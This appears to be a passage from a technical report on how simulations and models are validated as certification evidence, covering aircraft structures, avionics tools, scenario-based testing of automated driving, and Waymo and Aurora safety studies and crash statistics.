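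For a new aircraft, the manufacturer loads a real airframe in the most severe cases it can practically test and calculates the results for milder ones. These calculations are accepted as evidence because the application domain lies inside the validation domain. A bird-strike model validated on metal is not accepted for a composite part, because composites break in a different way. The engineers need new tests, and probably a new model.

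The hard cases lie in between, such as when a manufacturer raises the permitted weight of an approved aircraft. Most of the loads are familiar, but some exceed anything tested. EASA admits that the decision then rests on engineering judgement and can lead to long discussions with the manufacturer. It mentions the option of requiring another test whenever the calculated strain exceeds, for example, 80 per cent of the maximum allowed. It also warns that small changes add up, since ten successive load increases of 2 per cent raise the load by 22 per cent in total.

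Combinations of conditions also matter. If a manufacturer has tested a heavy aircraft only in light wind and a light aircraft only in strong wind, its tests cover the heaviest weight and the strongest wind, but not the two together. This is presumably why EASA wants the four windy landings flown close to the least favourable weight and balance.

Aircraft seats are an example of how an authority can allow for a model's remaining error. A seat passes its crash test if the forces on a dummy's head and spine stay below fixed limits, but repeated tests of the same design give somewhat different results. According to EASA, the guidance on seats therefore lowers the limits for calculated results by a margin based on that variation. The head-injury limit is 1,000, so if the margin were 10 per cent, a calculated score of 950 would fail, although a physical test with the same score would pass.

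Such a margin is only possible if engineers know roughly how wrong the model can be, and for flight characteristics they often do not. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that the models are too inaccurate to replace flight tests for many of the required flight conditions, and that the size of the error is unknown. For instance, the disturbed airflow around an aircraft in a steep turn with a failed engine is difficult to calculate.

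In *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023), helicopter researchers propose matching the evidence to the simulation's use. They ask the manufacturer to judge how much the approval relies on the simulation, how far the simulation goes beyond the test data and how credible its results are. This makes the judgement easier to review, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the measurements. In *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, EASA specialists Herman and Doeland note that even composite airframes, an established technology, depend heavily on physical tests to validate the calculations.

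### Software tools and machine learning

Avionics developers use software tools to write code, run tests and check results. Engineers have to either check everything a tool produces or show the authority that it can trust the tool by qualifying it, usually under DO-330, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

DO-330 sets five qualification levels for software tools. The strictest applies to a tool that writes code for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, because a fault in the tool could put a fault in the aircraft. Its developers have to work about as carefully as those who write flight software. A tool that checks test results needs much less evidence, because at worst it could overlook an existing fault. The same reasoning applies to a simulation used to determine whether autopilot software has passed a test, if nobody reviews the results.

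Qualification shows that a tool meets its specification for a stated use, so it is verification rather than validation. A fully qualified program could calculate a million landings correctly but use wind conditions that do not match reality.

Machine learning does not fit this system well. Developers of conventional avionics can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but a neural network that finds the runway in camera images gets its behaviour from training data. US and European regulators are still working on rules for such components, and their approaches differ. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate and to show that the training and test data represent them. EASA followed this in November 2025 with a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

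This applies the idea of a validation domain to data, but the boundaries are much harder to define. A manufacturer can state the lowest and highest elevation, weight and wind speed in its landing tests, but it has no comparable scale for the conditions that change how a runway looks to a camera, such as low sun on wet concrete, fresh rubber marks or a dirty lens. It therefore has no simple way to tell whether a new image lies inside the tested range.

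## Scenario libraries for automated driving

Other road users can do so many different things that no short list of measurements can describe city traffic. Developers of automated driving systems (ADS) therefore divide driving into scenarios, short situations such as another car cutting in ahead. They collect these scenarios in libraries and use them as the basis for tests. They run most of the tests in simulation and some on a track or road.

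### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, which EU rules now also use. More than one level is needed because safety experts have to discuss scenarios in words, while simulators need exact numbers.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, for example a slower car moving from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated car on a dry motorway. A logical scenario describes the same situation using variables with ranges. The automated car might travel at 60 to 130 kilometres per hour and the other car at 40 to 120, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can run in a simulator, fixes every value, for example 90 kilometres per hour for the automated car, 54 for the other car and 15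 metres for the gap.

### Which crashes a careful driver would avoid

Some cut-ins leave no room to brake, so a test needs a rule for which crashes count as failures. UN Regulation 157 contains such a rule for automated lane keeping systems. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed. In the concrete scenario above, the gap closes at 36 kilometres per hour, or 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

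The rule assumes that the automated car carries on for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It comes 3.5 metres closer before braking and another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres closer before the two speeds match, so it needs a gap of 11.8 metres. Dividing these distances by the closing speed v gives the regulation's formula. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

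at the moment the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The other car must also keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, allows only 0.25 seconds, so the required gap falls to 10.8 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation assumes much gentler braking of 2.4 metres per second squared, so the shuttle has to avoid a collision only if the gap is more than 22.4 metres.

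UN Regulation 157 also describes a "competent and careful" human driver, whose simulated performance separates preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. In the first of its two driver models, the driver notices the other car when it strays 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 g. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, reacting and braking take up 21 metres of the gap between the cars. If the other car began to stray 0.72 seconds before the gap is measured, the gap has already shrunk by 7.2 metres, so the driver needs a measured gap of 13.8 metres to avoid a crash.

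| Measured gap | Model driver | UN Regulation 157 | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Avoids the crash with 1.2 m to spare | Must avoid | Must avoid |
| 13 m | Hits the other car at 12 km/h | Must avoid | Must avoid |
| 11 m | Hits it at 23 km/h | No duty to avoid | Must avoid |
| 10 m | Hits it at 27 km/h | No duty to avoid | No duty to avoid |

Which collisions count as preventable depends on the choice of driver model. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways and 482 recordings of a car ahead braking hard. They ran each at ten starting distances, from 2 seconds behind the other car down to 0.2 seconds. They compared the UN formula, the two UN driver models and the safe-distance rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

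| Reference model | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 4,820 cases of the car ahead braking |
|---|---|---|
| UN formula | 349 | 2,202 |
| First UN driver model, brakes when a collision is near | 538 | 1,303 |
| Second UN driver model, anticipates and brakes gently | 387 | 15 |
| Safe-distance rules | 266 | 6 |

An ADS that crashed in 400 of these cut-ins would do better than the first UN driver model and worse than the other three. The differences are far larger when the car ahead brakes, because the formula and the first driver model do not account for its deceleration and start braking too late. All four are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver, and de Gelder and Op den Camp did not try to establish which comes closest.

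Reducing a recording to a few numbers also affects the result. In the UN version of a cut-in, the other car keeps a constant speed, but real drivers speed up or slow down. When de Gelder and Op den Camp added a constant acceleration, the simplified cut-ins agreed better with the recorded ones. For a car ahead that brakes, the UN's straight-line deceleration missed many failures that occurred with the recorded motion. They recommend requiring manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters, which seems reasonable when a simplified scenario is used as evidence.

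### Where the scenarios come from

Recorded driving shows how often each situation arises. The motorway recordings in that study were filmed by drones at six sites and cover about 110,000 vehicles and more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. They contain 2,992 cut-ins but no near-collisions, so the distances had to be shortened artificially.

Crash records are one source of scenarios. Investigators in Germany and China, for example, document crashes in depth for the databases GIDAS and CIDAS, and engineers can reconstruct these crashes in a simulator. But a crash database does not record how often the same situation ended harmlessly. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also found that studies using such records did not explicitly discuss how much their methods covered.

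Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded. The EU regulation suggests listing the objects in the operational design domain (ODD), what each might do and how the vehicle should respond. A cyclist, for instance, might ride in the lane or cross outside a crosswalk. The French transport ministry held a seminar for this purpose in September 2024, and its transport directorate, DGITM (2025), published the resulting lists of scenarios. Expert lists give no frequencies, so they cannot by themselves support an estimate of risk. They do help with extreme values, which is useful because the EU regulation says the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in databases.

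### Who holds the libraries

PEGASUS was a German research project, funded by the economics ministry, in which carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked out how to test automated motorway driving. It ended in 2019 and produced a published method and a prototype database. In Japan, the economy ministry funds SAKURA, in which the Japan Automobile Research Institute measures traffic to find realistic parameter ranges. The Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA, publishes its own method in *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0*, which has separate scenarios for motorcycles. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. Regulators anywhere can refer to it, but it does not include a scenario library.

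Safety Pool is a scenario library that the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI set up for governments as well as companies and researchers. The Dutch research organisation TNO runs another, StreetWise. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) also names ADScene and scenario.center. Each library has its own format and usually covers one region or country. The EU-funded project SUNRISE therefore built a common interface for searching several libraries at once, and a successor project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of the libraries' quality. The hosts keep their own databases, so an authority's access presumably still depends on the hosts' terms.

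An EU authority can approve a vehicle without searching any of these libraries. The manufacturer generates its own scenarios beyond the regulation's minimum set and documents its method. The authority reviews the documents and makes spot checks. In the European test of ACAS Xa, by contrast, EUROCONTROL used its own encounter model and ran the simulations itself. A vehicle authority that sees only the manufacturer's selection will find it harder to notice missing scenarios, so a shared library would be a useful independent check.

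### Measuring coverage

A count of test scenarios does not show how much of the ODD they cover, because the number of possible scenarios has no limit. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use percentages instead. They label each scenario with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle braking", and choose a number n of examples that they want for every combination of tag and scenario type. The coverage is

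(sum of min(n, number of examples found)) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

Suppose coverage counts at most n = 10 examples for each combination of tag and type, and a library with two tags and two types has 25, 10, 4 and 0 examples in the four combinations. Its coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0)/40, or 60 per cent, and the surplus examples in the first combination do not make up for the empty one.

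The analysis of the German motorway recordings used 18 tags and ten types of scenario. It found at least ten examples of each of the 180 combinations, so coverage was 100 per cent. None of the tags described weather, light or road layout, so a developer could reach the same score without any recordings made in rain.

They also measured how much of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. At first, 75 per cent did. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding the type "no vehicle ahead" raised the figure to 100 per cent without any new data. This check can reveal moments that the list fails to describe, but not whether its descriptions are detailed enough. For example, a car following a truck with a loose ladder would already count as "following".

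Within a logical scenario, engineers can test a grid of parameter values. A basic cut-in has five parameters: the speeds of the two vehicles, the distances between them ahead and to the side, and the speed of the sideways movement. Ten values for each give 100,000 tests. Adding road friction, curvature, gradient, light and rain raises the total to 10 billion. If each test takes one second, a thousand computers need 116 days, and engineers have to repeat the tests for the next software release. A grid that tests gaps of 10 and 15 metres, with none in between, will still miss a fault that appears only between 11 and 12 metres.

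Drawing scenarios at random avoids the explosion in numbers, because the number of draws needed does not depend on the number of parameters. If an ADS completes 3,000 cut-ins drawn in realistic proportions without a crash, then by the rule of three it crashes in at most about one cut-in in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a lower crash rate requires more draws or importance sampling.

Someone also has to decide where each range ends. UN Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" but does not quantify "foreseeable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) suggests choosing the ranges so that a car meets a scenario outside them less often than a fixed rate. Twenty drivers each covered a 50-kilometre route six times, which gave 63 hours of data with 297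 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. If the limit is one cut-in outside the ranges every ten hours, the ranges include cars cutting in at speeds as low as 70 per cent of the automated car's, or 10 per cent if the limit is one every 100 hours.

In the worked example above, the other car travels at 60 per cent of the automated car's speed, so the cut-in is foreseeable under the second limit but not the first. Both limits are illustrative and look too lax for a large fleet. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would meet about 100 cut-ins a day outside even the wider ranges. A stricter limit would be safer, but 63 hours of driving on one route provide little evidence about cut-ins that occur once in 10,000 hours.

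### From pass rates to risk

A library's overall pass rate is a poor measure of risk, because developers deliberately include many hard cases. The risk is again a sum over all scenarios, here of frequency times crash probability times deaths per crash. The table shows this calculation with invented figures, except for the frequency of cut-ins.

| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Pass rate | Deaths per crash | Deaths per 10 million hours |
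|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 99.9998% | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Driver on the wrong side of the road | 0.000001 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.84 |

The wrong-way driver scenario has the lowest pass rate, but pedestrians account for most of the deaths. The total death rate is just below one per 10 million hours, the indicative limit in the EU regulation. Manufacturers may justify a different limit.

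The pass rates must reflect how often each speed and distance occurs on the road, which a raw pass rate from a grid does not. They also carry sampling error. If a million simulated cut-ins produce two crashes, the true rate could be as high as seven per million.

An omitted scenario can matter far more than these errors, as in any estimate of an absolute accident rate. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers and authorities, accepts weighted simulation as one way to estimate the remaining risk. It warns that the estimate's validity depends on a sufficiently complete set of scenarios, and recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments.

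### Situations nobody thought of

It is difficult to show that a scenario set is complete, because every coverage figure is a percentage of some list, and a situation missing from the list cannot lower it. This problem matters more as approval extends beyond motorways. UN Regulation 185, for example, covers automated cars, buses and lorries, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records it as adopted in June 2026.

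Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining known elements in new ways. If a library describes roads, weather, objects and manoeuvres separately, a computer can combine a school, low sun, a stopped bus and a running child in one scenario, even if nobody has recorded them together. This addresses unforeseen combinations, which may well be the largest group of surprises, but not elements that are missing from the library.

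Statisticians can estimate how much a scenario library is missing without knowing what the missing scenarios are. De Gelder and colleagues cite work by Hauer and colleagues on estimating how many scenario types testing has not yet reached. A related method, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 20 types have appeared once in 100,000 recorded encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. At 30 encounters an hour, roughly the rate of cut-ins, braking cars and slower cars in the 63 hours of Dutch data, a car would meet a new type about every 170 hours.

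Such an estimate provides some information about unseen situations, but it is too coarse to establish how often they would cause deaths. If every unseen situation were fatal, showing that they occur less than once per 10 million hours would take 30 million recorded hours without a new type, by the rule of three. If only one in 1,000 were fatal, 30,000 hours would be enough to show the same fatality rate, but the actual share is unknown. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles the recorded driving, and that whoever sorts the recordings will recognise new types.

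Another reply is that a vehicle does not need a separate plan for every situation if one response, such as stopping, works in nearly all of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) applies this idea to automated parking. It limits speed to 30 kilometres per hour and requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path, with no exception for short gaps. In practice, the vehicle has to drive slowly enough to stop wherever somebody might step out, whether or not the library includes that scenario. The argument is much weaker on a motorway, where stopping for anything unfamiliar would itself cause crashes.

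Manufacturers can also add scenarios that their vehicles encounter in service. Ciuffo and colleagues describe developers continuously revising the set of scenarios. If developers cannot describe a new event with the existing vocabulary, they add a term, and if a value lies outside its range, they widen the range. They combine new terms with old ones to generate further tests. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to manage new traffic scenarios throughout the system's life and to report every year on its safety in use. The library can therefore improve after approval, but some of the additions will come from crashes that the approval was supposed to prevent.

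## Simulated miles and reconstructed crashes

Scenario tests usually last seconds, but developers of automated driving systems also run their software through whole simulated drives and add up the distance. Waymo (2026) reports billions of simulated miles, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads at the time.

A simulated mile is a mile that driving software covers in a virtual car, and the total number of miles is a poor measure of what the software had to do. In some simulations it has to interpret complete camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). In others it receives a finished list of nearby objects, so the test cannot show whether it would have detected them. The miles may also be repeats. A company that records a million miles and reruns them with a thousand versions of its software can report a billion simulated miles, but they include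 only a million miles of different streets and people.

### What a billion miles contains

Most driving is uneventful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. At that rate, a billion miles of driving would include about 4,000 such crashes. Driving that far at 25 miles per hour takes 40 million hours. If each crash situation lasts ten seconds, together they take up about 11 of those hours.

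In simulation, developers can skip ordinary traffic and test only emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 emergencies. If each lasted ten seconds at 25 miles per hour, the whole set would cover about 900 miles, but developers would probably learn more from it about the software's emergency responses than from millions of miles of ordinary traffic.

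Extra distance does not remove modelling errors either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of cut-in ends in a crash 200 times in a million on real roads but only 100 times in a million in the simulator, because the simulated drivers brake too readily. After a million runs, the 95 per cent interval is about 80 to 120 crashes per million. After 100 million runs, it narrows to about 98 to 102, but the estimate is still half the real rate because every run used the same simulated drivers.

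### Where the other drivers come from

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recorded drive, with every other road user following the path they took in reality. Their behaviour is realistic as long as the software drives as the original car did. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second. New software in the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a hazard that the original car ignored. The replayed car behind hits it after about three seconds, although a real driver would have braked. Replay can also hide a fault. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the test car merge, that driver slows down in every rerun, even when the new software merges too abruptly for anyone to react.

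Waymo has combined replay with modelled behaviour to estimate what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that the simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and calculates how the software would have continued driving. Analysts then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. They also simulate the other road users when their recorded behaviour would no longer be realistic.

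Simulating those people requires a reactive traffic model, in which each driver or pedestrian responds to the others. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe Waymo's model of "nominal" human behaviour and say research on it continues. Developers can learn normal behaviour from ordinary recordings, but many crashes begin when someone behaves abnormally. If simulated drivers always look and always brake, the software seems safer than it is. Tests of aircraft collision avoidance systems have a similar problem when they use the standard pilot model, which assumes that pilots follow every advisory.

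One remedy is to model crashes directly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator that reproduces four stages of a crash: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, makes an emergency response and collides. Its developers compared reaction times, braking and the mix of crash types with those in real crashes. They compared the shares of five broad crash categories using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If real crashes split 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent and generated ones 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the distance is (10 + 10)/2, or 10 percentage points. CrashSim matched real crashes more closely than competing methods did. But this measure covers only what crashes look like once they happen, so even a perfect score would not show how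 often they happen.

A learned world model also generates the surroundings, predicting what the car's sensors would record next given how the car moves. Waymo built its latest simulator, announced in February 2026, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can steer the car along a new route, rearrange the road and its users, or type a request for different weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Transport Topics reports that Wayve and Tesla have announced similar simulators.

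Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded images and break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no images were recorded from there. A world model generates convincing images of the missing views, but if the recording never showed the space behind a parked van, the simulation can't establish whether a child was standing there. Waymo acknowledges that quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation goes on, and has developed a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes.

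Waymo calls the world model's output "hyper-realistic" and shows examples, including a tornado and an elephant, but its announcement gives no measurement of realism. One useful check would be to run the same driving software on a recorded scene and a generated copy, then compare what it detects and when it brakes. A video can look right to a person and still lack the sensor noise that would make the software miss a pedestrian. There may be no lidar recordings of tornadoes or elephants to compare with. Until such measurements exist, the world model is better suited to finding faults in the driving software than to estimating how rare they are.

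### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's researchers have also tested its software on real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's first driverless service area, and simulated the software in place of one of the drivers.

| Whom the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
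|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

The perfect score in the top row is limited evidence of driving skill, because software can avoid many such crashes just by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. The responding role is a harder test, but in those simulations the other road user followed the reconstructed path whatever the software did. A real driver might have braked or swerved on seeing the Waymo react, which could have made the outcome better or worse.

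A set of past crashes also leaves out situations that human drivers handled without crashing, so the study can count collisions the software would fail to prevent but not new ones it would cause.

Scanlon and colleagues (2022) then compared the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. In 16 of the reconstructed crashes, the software was in the responding role. It avoided 12 of them, and the reference driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, and the reference driver reduced it by 84 per cent. A lead of two crashes out of 16 could easily be due to chance. The reference driver's own result is more informative, because it shows that attention and sobriety alone would have prevented most of these fatal crashes.

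### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Sixteen crashes are too few to justify approving software for a city. Kusano and colleagues describe the much larger test that Waymo used before removing the drivers from its cars in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each of the test's 13,000 scenarios, another road user does something surprising and the software has to respond. The other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist in 48 per cent of them.

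The team sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. A crash counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury exceeds 5 per cent in a crash between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for a child on foot, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians and for cyclists. Requiring a pass in each group prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad ones with pedestrians.

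NIEON's reaction time increases with the time a surprising event takes to unfold, following a straight line fitted to data from attentive drivers. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the line, which shortens the reaction times, and it did so for pedestrians and cyclists. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. This makes NIEON harder to beat, though Waymo itself decides where to set the line.

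Waymo's software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the number of collisions on either side, so readers cannot tell whether it passed narrowly. They do report that in one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new software version had more collisions than the previous one, because it braked early where the older version had passed close by. The team judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the scenario group still met the criterion.

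Most scenarios use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, sometimes with other vehicles moved or sped up afterwards to create an emergency. To check the simulator, the team repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. The team required at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. It also required the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one in most cases, which would mean that the simulated car brakes no better. Both conditions are sensible, but matching collision totals can hide mismatches in individual scenarios. The method also leaves out conflicts with other vehicles, which make up about half the test, because using a real car as a target is too dangerous.

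The team made two other simplifications. It did not simulate sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. It also ignored events after the first conflict, such as a third vehicle hitting the car after it swerves into the next lane, because simulating them would require predicting how other drivers react.

Kusano and colleagues also checked how complete their scenario set was by reviewing 419 simulated collisions from moments when test drivers had taken over. They found that 106 of these, or 25 per cent, were of kinds missing from the set, including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. The team had already searched crash databases and its own recordings systematically, so the gap suggests that other developers' scenario sets are incomplete too.

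### Aurora's case for driverless trucks

Aurora, a US company, used simulation in its safety case before it started driverless freight trips between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how staff define in advance what evidence would be enough for each claim in the safety case, then assemble it. An internal reviewer either closes the claim or asks for more evidence. By the end of October 2024, the company's measure of progress had reached 97 per cent. The reviewers work for the company that wants to launch, but defining the evidence in advance makes it harder for them to lower the standard later.

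According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), engineers turn common events from the road directly into simulated tests and create variations of rare ones. For situations the trucks have never met, the engineers build scenarios from a federal list of crash types. They use test tracks to fill gaps in the data. For example, Aurora's trucks had never encountered a person lying in their lane on a public road, so the company collected sensor data on such cases at a closed site.

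Aurora also reconstructed fatal truck crashes on the route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) concludes that the software would have prevented all 29. This result has the same weakness as the 52 successes in Chandler, because Aurora chose crashes in which the truck itself made the first mistake. Even if the reconstructions are accurate and the 29 crashes are a fair sample, the failure rate could be as high as about one in ten by the rule of three. Beuse gives no figure for how closely the simulated truck matches a real one.

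Aurora has not yet driven enough autonomous miles to test the claim. It had driven 440,000 by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Human drivers would cause about 0.005 deaths over that distance at the average US death rate used in the RAND calculation.

### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for others to measure their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

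| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure comes from only two Waymo crashes. Phoenix accounts for more than half of Waymo's miles but a much smaller share of human drivers' miles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the overall reduction only from 68 to 67 per cent. A 2024 Waymo study, which Teoh and colleagues cite, found a reduction of 55 per cent.

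The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, but people often do not report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

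The result depends on which incidents count. Including all 372 would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, but would compare scraped bumpers with police-reported crashes. A fairer check adds only the excluded incidents that mentioned police involvement, which the researchers found were 16 per cent of those they excluded across all companies. If that share holds for Waymo, its rate rises to about 2.3, still 44 per cent below the human one. The evidence that Waymo's rate is lower therefore looks solid, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

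Teoh and colleagues found an 81 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries. Waymo's own figure is very similar, at 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The company reported 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 actual injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 0.28 in the IIHS study. The human rates differ by a similar factor. Waymo probably counts more minor injuries, and its researchers have added estimates of unreported crashes to the human figures.

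Nearly half the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so part of the reduction comes from having fewer people to injure rather than from driving skill.

Another critic, Streetsblog USA (2026), calls human drivers a "way too low" safety bar and adds that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller advantage in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human-driver average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a vehicle safe. They also warn that the results may not apply to other companies or new cities. Waymo replied that the study confirms its earlier peer-reviewed analyses.

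### Whether the forecasts came true

Waymo's lower crash rates on the road do not directly confirm its simulation studies. Kusano and colleagues did not weight their scenarios by how often they occur, so their test cannot predict a crash rate. It also compares the software with a driver who never looks away, while the road studies compare it with the average driver.

The simulated and real records also cover different crashes. Waymo's simulated collision count leaves out cases in which its car is standing still or another vehicle hits it from behind, although the injury count includes rear impacts. In 28 of the 64 real crashes, the Waymo was stationary, so the simulated collision count would have left them out.

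The Chandler study examined deaths, about which the IIHS study provides almost no information. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about one time in three.

Webb and colleagues argue that neither simulation nor driving is enough alone, and describe a method that could be used to compare the two directly. In a simulated deployment, Waymo runs software on large amounts of recorded driving, including ordinary traffic, and estimates its collision rate. The company could publish that estimate before a release and the actual rate afterwards, using the same definition of a crash. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, 50 million miles would produce about 35 crashes, enough to detect a forecast error of more than about a third. Waymo now drives that far in a few months,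 although it may have changed the software again by then.

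## How the credibility of a driving simulation is assessed

Before a vehicle goes on sale, it has no service record to compare with a simulated forecast, so an authority has to judge the simulator itself. The European Union's rules for this are in the regulation on fully automated vehicles that the European Commission adopted in 2022. Part 4 of its Annex III describes a credibility assessment, a structured review of how far people can trust a simulation for a stated purpose. The Commission left Part 4 unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated parking.

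The review covers the whole toolchain, meaning the combined models and software that run the virtual tests. It includes more than validation, which compares simulation results with real measurements. In their guidance on the regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues explain that real-world data are hard to obtain, so validation covers only a limited range of conditions. Toolchains also differ too much for common accuracy limits to be meaningful. The regulation therefore sets no fixed tolerances like those for flight simulators, and manufacturers must choose and justify their own limits.

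### Five properties of a braking simulation

A braking test with invented figures can show how the assessment works. An automated car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, when a dummy pedestrian comes into view. In the simulation, the car takes 0.5 seconds to detect the dummy and apply the brakes, and covers 7 metres in that time. It then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which takes another 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres. The simulated stopping distance is 21 metres. The manufacturer then repeats the test with a real car on a track.

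The regulation names five properties that make a simulation credible.

| Property | Meaning | In the braking test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks that come with it | It models brakes, tyres and a camera, but not worn brake pads |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Whether the real car also stops in about 21 metres |
| Correctness | How sound and robust its data and algorithms are | Whether the program solves the braking equations properly |
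| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Whether the engineers would notice an unrealistic result |
| Fitness for purpose | How well it suits the operational design domain and the planned assessment | Whether it covers the speeds and road surfaces the car will meet |

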